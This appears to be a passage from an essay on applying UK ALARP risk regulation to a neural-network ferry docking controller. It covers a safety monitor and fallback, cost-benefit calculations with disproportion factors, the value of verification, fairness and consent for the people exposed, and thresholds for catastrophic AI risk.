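At 2 metres a second, the ferry needs 48 metres: 40 to brake at 0.05 metres per second squared, 6 for a 3-second delay and 2 as a margin. If it comes closer than that at this speed, the fallback takes over. Once the ferry is slow enough for contact to be harmless, the monitor lets the network finish the docking.

Ruling out a fast collision with the quay then requires a proof only about the fallback's deceleration, the delay and the sensor error, not about the large network. These problems are small enough for sound verification methods. The protection is still incomplete, because a ferry can drift sideways into a moored boat, and a faulty position sensor can give wrong data to both the monitor and the network.

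**Crew takeover.** An officer stands by to take the controls. This is in principle the weakest of the five, because the officer must notice a rare fault within seconds after thousands of uneventful dockings.

A safeguard can also create risk, and ONR wants dutyholders to consider what happens when a safeguard acts needlessly. If the monitor stopped the ferry needlessly in one of every 1,000 dockings, there would be 200 such stops in 20 years. If each stop caused an average of 0.0005 deaths, from falls or from the ferry drifting into traffic, the total would be 0.1 deaths. If the new risk arises from the same hazard that the safeguard addresses, HSE offsets it against the safeguard's benefit. If it arises from a different hazard, the operator must reduce it separately, and must drop the safeguard if the new risk would still be greater than the risk the safeguard prevents.

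### What the operator must spend

The ferry makes 200,000 dockings in 20 years. With an ε of 10⁻⁶ and an average of one death per violation, the claim implies 0.2 deaths over that time. If the monitor and fallback prevented 90 per cent of violations, they would avert 0.18 deaths.

To compare this with a cost, analysts use the value of preventing a fatality, which represents what society will pay for a small reduction in many people's risk. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives £1,336,800, a figure from 2003. Goodfellow (2025), in *CBA to demonstrate ALARP update*, a presentation for pipeline operators, puts it at about £2 million after inflation. The ferry's operator should use the government's value at the time of its decision, but £2 million will do for illustration. The monitor's benefit is then

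0.18 × £2 million = £0.36 million.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject any monitor that cost more than this benefit, but under ALARP the operator first multiplies the benefit by the proportion factor. HSE records that its nuclear inspectors, drawing on its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, used as rules of thumb a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. According to the checklist, a factor above 10 is unlikely even for an explosion that kills 20 people.

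| Factor | Most that the operator must spend on the monitor and fallback |
|---|---|
| 2 | £0.72 million |
| 3 | £1.08 million |
| 10 | £3.6 million |

If the monitor and fallback cost £1 million, whether they are reasonably practicable depends on the choice of disproportion factor. The commuter's risk is midway between HSE's two boundaries on a logarithmic scale, which would support a mid-range factor. But HSE also wants the factor to reflect the severity of major accidents, and if every fatal accident is a total loss, the ferry's risk is right at the criterion for accidents with 50 deaths. The operator would therefore struggle to defend a factor as low as 2.

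Preventing deaths is also only part of the benefit. HSE's worked example is a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over 25 years is worth £9,283, including £6,684 for the deaths. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend about £93,000. If injuries added the same proportion to the ferry's figures, the benefit of the monitor would rise to £0.5 million, and £1 million would be only twice that.

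HSE also limits what counts as a cost. The operator may include installation, training, maintenance and continuing business losses, but not luxury versions of the equipment. The operator must deduct any savings, such as fewer repairs to the hull, and can't count a week out of service if it could fit the monitor during a planned refit.

HSE also leaves out costs to other people, which matters for the lower approach speed. An extra minute at each docking would take about 8,300 hours of passengers' time a year. At £10 an hour, this would come to nearly £1.7 million over 20 years, and counting it could make the measure look far too expensive.

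Discounting makes little difference here. HSE's 2003 discount rates are at least 3.5 per cent a year for future costs and at most 1.5 per cent for safety benefits, so discounting reduces future costs more than future benefits. If the £1 million is spent as £400,000 at the start and £30,000 a year afterwards, discounting lowers the ratio of cost to benefit from 2.8 to 2.7.

### Comparing the measures with each other

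The table below applies the same method to three measures the operator could add to the network. The costs and shares of deaths prevented are invented, and the table omits injuries and discounting.

| Measure | Expected deaths prevented | Deaths averted in 20 years | Value | Cost over 20 years | Cost ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower approach speed | 50 per cent | 0.10 | £0.20 million | £0.4 million | 2 |
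| Monitor and fallback | 90 per cent | 0.18 | £0.36 million | £1.0 million | 2.8 |
| Additional officer ready to take over | 30 per cent | 0.06 | £0.12 million | £2.4 million | 20 |

With a factor of 5, the first two measures pass and the officer fails. HSE would then ask whether to use an officer for part of the service, because a measure that costs too much to apply everywhere may be practicable where the risk is highest. If half of all violations happened in the busiest tenth of dockings, an officer for those alone would cost £0.24 million and avert 0.03 deaths, worth £0.06 million. The ratio of cost to benefit would fall to 4, so the measure would pass.

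The measures overlap, so the order in which the operator considers them can change the answer. Once the ferry slows, only 0.1 expected deaths remain. The monitor would avert 0.09 of these, worth £0.18 million, and its ratio of cost to benefit would rise to 5.6. An operator who slowed the ferry first could therefore reject the monitor, and would then leave five times as many expected deaths as one who fitted the monitor first.

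Comparing the monitor only with doing nothing more is a mistake. *Interpreting ALARP*, an Adelard consultancy paper by Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, avoids it by comparing whole designs. A design fails the paper's test if another has a lower risk and either costs less or achieves the reduction at a proportionate cost. Replacing the lower speed with the monitor would cost another £0.6 million and avert another 0.08 deaths, worth £0.16 million. The extra cost is 3.75 times the extra benefit, so the slower ferry without a monitor is not ALARP. HSE reaches the same result by refusing to accept a significantly cheaper option that gives less protection.

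With the monitor fitted, slowing down as well would avert only another 0.01 deaths and cost £0.4 million, 20 times the benefit. Nearly all the benefit of the two measures comes from the monitor, so a regulator that trusted the figures would have little reason to insist on slowing down too. HSE's wording could still be read as requiring both, because together they cost only 3.7 times their benefit.

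Conversely, an operator could split a measure into parts to justify rejecting it. A monitor with no fallback can only sound an alarm, and a fallback never takes over without a monitor to trigger it. An operator who assessed them separately could reject each as money spent for almost no benefit, so parts that work only together need a single assessment.

### If the violation probability is wrong

All these benefits are proportional to ε, which may be wrong for the reasons that make a simulator an uncertain guide to the harbour. The limit on spending for the monitor and fallback moves with it:

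| True violation probability | Deaths averted in 20 years | Limit with a factor of 2 | Limit with a factor of 3 | Limit with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.018 | £72,000 | £108,000 | £360,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.18 | £720,000 | £1.08 million | £3.6 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 | £7.2 million | £10.8 million | £36 million |

The error grows because the factor should rise with the risk. At 10⁻⁷ the commuter's risk is broadly acceptable, and a factor of 2 might do. At 10⁻⁵ the risk equals the public limit, and the factor should be 10. A 100-fold rise in ε therefore raises the amount the operator must be willing to spend 500-fold, from £72,000 to £36 million. The option of using an officer, rejected earlier, also passes at 10⁻⁵, with a ratio of 2.

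HSE anticipates a milder form of this problem. It notes in its checklist that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If the cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, this is not a compelling reason to reject a measure, unless the operator has already used the extreme value. Uncertainty about a simulator can be much larger.

The calculation is therefore stronger evidence that the operator must adopt a measure than that the operator can omit it. A monitor that is worth buying at an ε of 10⁻⁶ is worth even more if the network is worse than claimed, but a measure rejected at 10⁻⁶ may have been rejected only because the claim was too optimistic.

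HSE recommends cost-benefit analysis mainly where good practice is missing, out of date or a poor fit. Those are also the cases with the least experience from which to estimate the inputs, which is a good reason for HSE's rule that such an analysis can never be the whole of an ALARP argument.

### Whether a proof is itself a safety measure

The developer could also spend money on proving that the network is safe. If a sound proof is practicable, must the operator obtain one?

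On one reading, the duty to reduce risk does not require a proof that the network is safe. Menon and colleagues point out that greater confidence in a risk estimate does not change the risk itself. The Edwards test weighs the cost of a measure against the risk it averts, and a proof alone averts none. The money spent on it might have reduced the risk if it had gone to better fenders.

The other reading starts from the Court of Appeal's definition of risk as the possibility of danger. A sound bound could exclude that possibility for the modelled ferry, but a sample could not. In practice, when a proof fails, the developer also looks for the reason, sometimes finds a real fault, and retrains the network or restricts its use.

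The operator can estimate the value of this second effect. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the network has a fault that would cause a violation in one real docking out of 1,000, but that the simulator triggers too rarely to reveal. In 200,000 dockings the fault would cause 200 violations and about 200 deaths, so the expected loss is 2 deaths, or £4 million. Withdrawing the network after the first violation would cut this to at most 0.01 deaths, or £20,000. With a factor of 10, a proof certain to expose the fault would be worth up to £40 million if the operator kept using the network, and up to £200,000 if the operator withdrew it. The case for paying for a proof is therefore much weaker if the operator can be trusted to withdraw the network after the first violation.

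Menon and colleagues report no consensus on how ALARP should treat confidence, and say that it may be valid to use either a worst-case or an expected estimate of risk. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the ferry's whole safety argument is wrong, and nothing is known about the risk if it is. The worst-case bound is then 0.01 violations per docking, which implies 2,000 deaths in 20 years. Any study that removed the doubt would appear to save more lives than all the physical safeguards combined, although it might change nothing on the ferry. It is more sensible to use expected risk and take into account the chance that the evidence leads to a better decision.

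So a proof counts as a measure to the extent that it might change the design or its use, but it may be necessary anyway as evidence. HSE demands more rigorous arguments where the initial risk is greater. If the standard depended on the claimed risk instead, a developer could reduce the evidence required by claiming a lower ε. A controller that could drown 50 people therefore needs a rigorous argument, however low the claimed probability of that happening.

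A safety argument can be rigorous without a proof, and HSE doesn't ask for the impracticable. It may be impossible to obtain a useful sound bound for the large network, however much effort goes into it. A proof for the fallback is feasible and takes far less effort, so an operator would find it hard to defend leaving it out. Choosing a smaller network because it can be verified is a design change, so the operator has to consider it like any other measure, whichever reading of the duty is right.

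### A published method for valuing verification

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide how much verification is worth doing. Three of its five authors list HSE among their affiliations. The paper defines model risk as the expected cost of using a model, averaged over the situations in which it will be used and the outputs it may give. A model has no such risk if nobody uses its output, so the analyst first has to establish which decisions depend on that output.

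Their example is a neural network that examines X-ray images of welds for three kinds of defect. They tested it on 246 images and compared three strategies. An inspector could examine every image at £350 per image, the network could decide alone, or the inspector could check only the images in which the network reported one of the two more serious defects. They assumed that the inspector never makes a mistake, which is unrealistic but makes the comparison as hard as possible for the network.

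| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Network with selective checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas pockets) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration (incomplete weld) | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

These are expected costs per image, including repairs and failures. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the selective checks are cheapest overall only when more than about 84.5 per cent of welds are sound.

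The network recognised all 60 incomplete welds in the test, but relying on it for such welds still costs more than relying on the inspector, because 60 successes don't prove that it never misses one. The authors' statistical model puts the chance that it calls an incomplete weld sound at about 1 in 64. A failure costs £97,500 on average, so this possibility alone adds roughly £1,500 per incomplete weld. The added cost would fall if the network recognised more incomplete welds without missing any.

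They then calculate the value of information, which is the expected saving from choosing a strategy after further tests instead of before them. For 100 images of incomplete welds, perfect knowledge of the network's reliability would be worth £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no plausible test result would change the choice of strategy. Verification is therefore most valuable where it might change a decision, even if uncertainty is greater elsewhere.

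Another 6.9 million runs of the same simulator would probably not change any of the ferry operator's decisions, but a few hundred trials of the fallback in the real harbour might. If the ferry decelerated less sharply in those trials than expected, the monitor's stopping distance would be too short.

Di Francesco and colleagues treat model risk as ALARP once further verification would cost more than it saves. This is a weakness in their account because it applies the break-even point of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which *ALARP—What does it really mean?* identifies as conflicting with the requirement of gross disproportion. If the £5,107 were all safety benefits, a disproportion factor of 3 would require the operator to pay up to about £15,000 for verification. Users would have to add this factor to the method, which can accommodate it.

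### Whether statistical verification can be good practice

If regulators recognised sampled bounds as good practice, an operator could follow a standard method instead of defending its own. HSE defines good practice as a standard for controlling risk, which sampling does not do. ONR's broader definition includes methods of risk analysis, so a verification method could qualify in principle.

To count as good practice, a method that delivers ε and β would have to meet HSE's conditions. The practice must have a clear scope, exist in writing or as a well-defined custom, and take account of individual and societal risk. It should also favour inherent safety and physical controls over procedures. The method alone meets few of these conditions. It would need rules for choosing the operating distribution, testing the simulator against reality, counting discarded versions of the network and converting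 ε into risk. Even if every developer reported such bounds, widespread use would not make them good practice.

ONR's guidance on computer-based safety systems already recognises statistical testing as support for engineering evidence, and an operator cannot reasonably claim more for it now. The monitor, the fallback and the limits on operation do most to control the risk.

The operator also can't wait for practice to settle, because existing law already requires dutyholders to identify and manage risks from AI, as HSE (2026) recorded at a board meeting in January. ONR has published a policy on how inspectors use good practice. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the policy lets inspectors draw on industry and international sources and stresses that the law does not prescribe good practice. Dutyholders may therefore use another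 approach if they can show that it meets the legal duty. In novel cases, ONR treats good practice as the starting point for a more detailed demonstration.

A first approval could make later ones easier. When an operator builds several reactors to one design, ONR may accept the completed plant as a template for the rest without reopening earlier ALARP arguments, provided that overall risks are low and the operator takes account of experience and differences between sites. A similar policy might help a second ferry on the same route, but not a ferry in another harbour, because the old ε would not apply there.

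### Why ALARP for each part does not give ALARP for the whole

Menon and colleagues studied safety arguments from several industries and found that dutyholders commonly show that the risk from each hazard is ALARP, then conclude that the risk of the whole system is also ALARP, usually without justifying that step. They list several ways in which this inference can fail.

The list of hazards may be incomplete, or one cause may produce several hazards. A measure against one risk may increase another, as when a defence against fire on a submarine makes drowning more likely. Several measures may rely on the same limited resource. The ferry's captain might be the fallback for a bad docking, a fire and a passenger overboard, and each analysis could reasonably assume that the captain was free. A collision that started a fire and threw someone into the water would need all three responses at once.

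Comparing costs with benefits can also mislead when one purchase reduces several risks. Suppose a second position sensor costs £600,000 and averts £50,000 worth of harm from each of three kinds of accident: docking accidents, collisions at sea and groundings. If a different analyst assesses each kind, each finds a cost-to-benefit ratio of 12 and rejects the sensor. The total benefit is £150,000, which makes the ratio 4. HSE requires the operator to count every benefit of a measure, even if the operator identified the measure for only one kind of accident.

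Contracts can cause this error. Menon and colleagues note that buyers of complex military systems often ask each supplier for a separate ALARP case. In their example, one team is responsible for training and another for operations. Realistic training in the dark is more dangerous than training in daylight, so the training team could reduce its risk by avoiding night training, but crews would then be less prepared for real missions. A buyer who considers both stages can accept more risk in training to save more lives in operations.

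The ferry has a similar conflict. Officers who never dock the vessel will lose the skill to take over from the network. Regular manual dockings would keep them in practice, but if the network is safer than the crew, each one adds a little risk. The network's developer would see only that extra risk. The operator, who is responsible for the whole service, must weigh that risk against the benefit of better takeovers, and can't meet its duty by collecting a certificate from each supplier.

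### Using the calculation to remove a safeguard

In the example, the additional officer costs £2.4 million because the post is new. On a ferry that is already docked by its crew, a qualified officer is already at the controls. The operator could then use the ratio of 20 to justify removing this officer, arguing that keeping them is a grossly disproportionate expense.

HSE doesn't allow this argument, because a dutyholder can't use cost-benefit analysis to undermine existing standards, or to argue against relevant good practice unless the alternative is "demonstrated unequivocally to be at least as effective". A dutyholder can change safeguards when circumstances change, as long as the risk remains ALARP. Before removing the officer, the operator would therefore have to show that the network with its monitor is at least as safe as the present crew in the same weather and traffic.

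A low ε cannot show this, because it contains no information about the crew and depends on a simulator whose errors the officer is partly there to guard against. The operator could instead keep the officer for the first years of service and record how often takeovers are necessary and how they turn out. If takeovers are frequent, the operator will need to revise both the 30 per cent in the calculation and the violation probability behind it before anyone considers removing the post.

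## Whether the people exposed can reasonably be asked to bear the risk

The ferry's operator can meet a numerical limit, count the deaths each safeguard would avert and justify every safeguard it rejects without consulting any passengers. HSE accepts that a risk can be tolerable to society even though some people, perhaps including the commuter, would not agree to have it imposed on them. An operator or regulator who overrides that objection needs a better reason than that this has been British regulatory practice since 1988.

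### Why HSE combines three tests

HSE justifies using equity, utility and technology tests together by arguing that they make up for one another's faults. The equity test sets an upper limit on risk, which stops an operator from putting one commuter in grave danger to save thousands of other people a few pence each. But the limit alone gives the operator no reason to reduce the risk below it.

The utility test supplies that reason. But by itself it sets no upper limit on risk, and HSE adds that it does not account for the belief that some hazards are morally unacceptable whatever their benefits.

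The technology test, which HSE applies mainly by expecting relevant good practice, protects people whose exposure is brief. On a ferry that sailed only a few times each summer, nobody's yearly risk would be high and few precautions would be worth their cost. HSE still expects good practice however brief the exposure, just as a machine needs its guard even if someone uses it for only a minute.

A principled reason for having all three tests is that each addresses a different complaint a passenger could make: that the danger is too great, that the operator could cheaply have reduced it, or that the operator left out a precaution that other operators take.

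HSE's other argument, that its tests resemble those of everyday life, in which people ignore some risks, refuse others and weigh up the rest, is weaker. Someone who hurries across a road takes a risk to save their own time, but on the ferry the operator decides what risk the passengers face. One of the benefits for which HSE says people tolerate risks is "lower cost of production", and the operator might keep all of that saving.

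Custom partly determines where the boundaries lie, and HSE acknowledges that they can differ between societies, and between peace and war. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper on the most capable general-purpose AI systems, points out that a rule for accepting risk may reflect an ethical viewpoint, such as utility, fairness or human rights. People rarely make that viewpoint explicit, though HSE does state its own. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set such thresholds, which is a good reason not to let the ferry's operator choose its own limit.

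### Consent and a share of the benefit

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to the way risk analysts add up everyone's risks and benefits, because a benefit to one person can then cancel a danger to another. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from each person's right not to have others expose them to risk. An absolute right would forbid driving and much else, so he allows an exception when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another but all benefit from being able to travel.

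HSE's discussion of electricity suggests a defence of the tolerability framework. Electricity kills people every year, at an individual risk of about one in a million, but it also lights and heats homes and runs life-support machines. HSE argues that many activities with such low risks together help people live longer, healthier lives. Someone who gains from hundreds of them has a reason to accept a small risk from each. Requiring everyone's consent would also let one passenger veto a service that all the others wanted.

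This reply justifies the ferry service better than it justifies the network. The commuter already had a ferry that its crew docked, so the relevant benefit is whatever the network adds, such as fewer accidents, later sailings or lower fares. If the operator keeps the wages it saves, the commuter takes on a new risk without gaining anything, and so do people waiting on the quay to meet someone. A regulator who adopted Hansson's criterion would ask what each exposed group gains from the change, which the ALARP calculation does not show.

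Buying a ticket is poor evidence of consent to the risk, especially for an islander with no other way to get to work. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish social acceptance from ethical acceptability, since people may accept a technology only because they lack information or realistic alternatives. They would also ask who has the power to accept the risk and who can obtain protection or redress.

The operator could give passengers more say by announcing which sailings use the network and keeping some crew-docked sailings for the first few years. It could also promise compensation without making victims prove what went wrong inside the network. The risk would still be imposed on many of them, but they would have more control over it. HSE cites research that found control to be one of the most important influences on how people see man-made hazards, along with how well the hazard is understood,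 how fairly the risk is distributed and whether people accept it voluntarily.

### Money values for life

Many people find it offensive to compare the price of a safeguard with a sum of money for each death averted. HSE says the sum reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not the value of anyone's life. Its 2001 figure of £1 million meant that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each paid £10, they would raise £1 million and avert one death on average. At the £2 million used for the ferry, removing the commuter's entire claimed risk for a year would be worth £20.

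An operator that rejects a safeguard costing £5 million for each death averted has decided that averting a death is not worth £5 million, whether or not it writes that valuation down. Publishing the figure lets passengers see and dispute the decision.

Part of the objection still holds, because the figure describes what people would pay for their own safety, and the operator uses it to decide how much to spend on someone else's. A commuter who would pay only £20 to remove an existing risk might demand far more to accept a new one from a company. HSE defends the disproportion factor as a bias towards safety when estimates are imprecise, but the factor also partly allows for this difference.

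The figure also makes sense only for small risks. Hardly anyone would accept certain death in exchange for £2 million. An operator who knew that the next docking would kill a particular passenger could not justify going ahead because cancelling would cost £3 million.

### Rare accidents that kill many people

A calculation based on expected deaths can hide the possibility of a disaster. HSE replies that it considers societal risk separately and does not always rely on numbers. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that offer certain adventure activities. The historical risk of death was low, and regulators normally reserve licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. Public consultation nevertheless supported licensing, which HSE attributes to the high standard of care that society expects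 from organisations that look after young people.

Giving extra weight to disasters can be unfair to people who die in smaller accidents. Suppose an operator can afford to prevent either one accident that would kill 50 people or 60 accidents that would each kill one. If it prevents the single large accident, ten more people die than if it had prevented the small ones, and the families of those killed in the small accidents could reasonably ask why their relatives counted for less. HSE admits that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing different kinds of death, such as a child's and an older person's.

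A better defence of societal criteria is that disasters do harm beyond the deaths they cause. Losing the ferry and everyone aboard could devastate a small island and destroy confidence in every other automated vessel. That harm justifies a limit on how often such accidents may happen and closer scrutiny of anything that could cause one, but it doesn't justify treating a life lost in a large accident as more valuable than one lost in a small accident.

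### Aven's objection to bare probabilities

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, argues that a probability is a poor basis for accepting a risk unless it comes with an account of the knowledge behind it. Two analysts may both estimate 10⁻⁶, one from decades of records and the other from assumptions about a machine nobody has operated. In 2009, Roger Flage and Aven proposed that analysts also rate the strength of their knowledge. Knowledge is weak if, for instance, the assumptions are strong simplifications, reliable data are missing, experts disagree or nobody understands the phenomena well.

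By these criteria, the ferry's developer has strong knowledge of how the network behaves in the simulator but much weaker knowledge of how it will behave in the harbour. The technical reasons to doubt ε therefore matter morally, because the passengers bear the consequences of the operator's ignorance as well as the measured risk. If the operator tells them only the probability, it leaves out the uncertainty they are also being asked to bear.

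HSE's framework partly answers this objection. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of no risk, although it allows that a thorough and persistent search that finds nothing may be informative. It also demands stricter precautions as uncertainty increases. The rating in Aven's proposal is a judgement, so an operator could overstate its own knowledge. But a harbour pilot could easily dispute a claim that the developer understands the gusts beside the quay, even if the pilot could not dispute a figure of 10⁻⁶.

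Koessler and colleagues add that a numerical threshold may encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. They recommend that thresholds inform but not determine decisions about advanced AI until the estimates become more reliable. A ferry is much easier to analyse than a general-purpose AI system, but its operator has the same incentive.

### Failures that someone could have found

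If the ferry's network has a fault, the combinations of wind, current and traffic that trigger it are already fixed, but nobody has identified them.

One could argue that this makes no moral difference. Before boarding, the commuter has the same chance of dying whether the danger is an undiscovered fault in the network or a valve that breaks at random. In either case, nobody knows which docking will go wrong, so nobody is knowingly sacrificing anyone.

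The difference is that a developer can search for the gust that makes the network fail, whereas nobody can predict when a sound valve will break. If the search succeeds, the operator can cancel sailings in such gusts at little cost, and no passenger has to bear that part of the risk. Ignorance is therefore an excuse only to the extent that further searching was impracticable. The mine owner in *Marshall v Gotham* had this excuse, because nobody knew how to detect slickenside before a roof fell.

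The duty to search for failures must have a limit, or it would become a demand for proof. But regulators should not treat failures an operator avoided finding more leniently than those it found, because that would reward operators for not looking. The regulator could agree a minimum search in advance, including deliberate attempts to make the network fail, and require the developer to report every failure.

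The operator should correct or avoid each failure it finds, even if ε still meets the target. One violation in 6.9 million simulated dockings might raise the bound only slightly. But if the operator knew which gust had caused the violation and sailed in that gust anyway, it would expose the people aboard that day to a likely accident, and the low average risk over other days would not justify that to them.

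### When the failures fall on one route or group

A known share of failures is easier to justify if everyone has a similar chance of suffering them. Suppose the operator runs ten equally busy routes with an overall ε of 10⁻⁶, but every violation happens on the route to one exposed island. A regular commuter from that island would be at the public limit, like the commuter who travelled only at the busiest times, while commuters on the other nine routes would face no risk from this cause.

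The risk can also be uneven aboard a single ferry. The 0.02 chance of death in a violation is an average. It might be 0.11 for the tenth of passengers who cannot move quickly and 0.01 for everyone else. For people who make 500 crossings a year, this gives

500 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.11 = 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 18,000 a year, for a passenger who cannot move quickly, and

500 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000 a year, for other passengers.

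Sampling more dockings would not reveal this difference, because ε is the same for everyone aboard.

HSE has dealt with a similar problem in homes. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, a risk below the broadly acceptable boundary. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, and their tenants, often young people, faced a greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity even though the average risk was low. For workplaces, it assesses the risk to a separate hypothetical person for each exposed population and may require measures for particular places, times or groups. It also expects dutyholders to adapt precautions for people who do not fit the assumed profile, such as someone who is colour-blind.

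In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman and William Widen imagine an automated driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people died before, 20 of them pedestrians, 50 would die with the system, 40 of them pedestrians. Deaths among other road users would fall from 80 to 10. Counting only total deaths strongly favours the system, but more pedestrians would die so that other people could be safer.

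Koopman and Widen also report that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by the San Francisco Fire Department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. This does not prove that robotaxis were more dangerous there, because the district has some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country and a fair comparison would need the distance robotaxis drove in each area. But it shows why a regulator should ask where failures occur as well as how many occur.

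Sometimes the operator can't avoid an uneven risk, because one harbour is windier than the others. It should then calculate a separate bound for the route to that harbour, show that the people there benefit from the network and that their risk is within the limits, and give them extra protection where practicable. If it can cheaply lower the risk for the most exposed people, for instance by using the crew on the windy route, it should do so even if the average risk is already acceptable.

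### How much safety people ask for

The public may expect an automated system to be safer than a person doing the same task. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people and estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. About half of the respondents wanted the risk to be roughly 100 times lower than in existing traffic.

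The respondents were answering about hypothetical vehicles, and they may change their minds after using real ones. A survey also can't settle whether a risk is fair, since a majority might accept a danger that falls on someone else. But if the ferry's passengers had similar expectations, a network only as safe as the crew would disappoint them.

### ALARP as both too strict and too lax

Koopman and Widen complain that ALARP may be too strict for new technology and also too lax, and both can be true. ALARP could require the ferry's operator to buy a £1 million monitor for a network that was already safer than the crew, yet let another operator use a network that its passengers would find too dangerous.

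They propose calling a system acceptably safe only if it satisfies a set of constraints, which can include limits on total risk, individual risks and patterns of harm. A vehicle might have to stop fully at every stop sign, even if rolling through when the road looked clear would prevent some rear-end collisions. On the ferry, a constraint might forbid the network from docking while anyone is in the water nearby, whatever the estimated chance of hitting them.

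Constraints can protect a group whose losses are hidden by an average, but someone has to choose them and decide what happens when they conflict. If every affected group could add its own constraint, each would have something close to the individual veto that makes universal consent unworkable. HSE's framework already has one constraint, an upper limit on individual risk. Adding a few more, such as a ban on making any group of passengers less safe than they were with the crew, would answer the complaint that ALARP is too lax without abandoning it.

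### When the possible loss seems unlimited

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply ALARP to safety cases for the most advanced AI systems. They observe that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a company might choose to deploy the system if it judged that measures to reduce the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

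The suggestion does not work if the loss really is infinite. Any reduction in its probability would have infinite value, so no finite cost could be disproportionate. The company would have to keep reducing the risk forever or abandon the system. It also could not rank its options, because a 10 per cent chance and a 1 per cent chance of an infinite loss have the same expected value.

Putting a finite figure on the loss only moves the difficulty to the probability. At £2 million each, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to £16 quadrillion, leaving out any value for later generations. The benefit of removing the risk would then be:

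| Probability of the catastrophe | Value of removing the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | £16 million |
| 1 in 1 million | £16 billion |
| 1 in 100 | £160 trillion |

If nobody can say which row is closest to the truth, the calculation can support almost any decision. Also, the £2 million value comes from small risks to individuals, and there is no good reason to think it applies to the death of everyone.

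Part of the proposal works without numbers. Feakins and colleagues want developers to record hazards and precautions from a system's design until its withdrawal, not just test the finished product. An assessor could use such a record to find an effective precaution that the developer had left out, but not to show that the remaining risk was tolerable.

HSE's framework does not support deploying such a system on ALARP grounds alone. HSE allows that some consequences may be too extreme to risk, however unlikely. Holmes's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, which gives his personal views as an HSE official, quotes a similar official policy that some irreducible risks may be too serious to permit, whatever the economic consequences.

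People can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology, so it would be absurd to ban everything that might conceivably cause one. One way to draw the line is to use HSE's two conditions for precaution: there must be good reason, based on evidence or a plausible causal explanation, to believe that serious harm might occur, and the risk must be too uncertain to evaluate with confidence. Regulators can then assume that the danger is high and require strict controls, as Holmes says they might for work with genetically modified organisms. If no control can be trusted to work, HSE would consider a ban.

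Feakins and colleagues leave the decision on residual risk to the "risk owner", the organisation responsible for the system. This arrangement is hard to defend when the possible victims include everyone and most of the profit goes to the company. It is easier to defend for the ferry's operator, because the ferry's worst accident could kill the 50 people aboard and some others nearby. The operator can therefore estimate the loss, and a regulator can check whether it has treated those people fairly.
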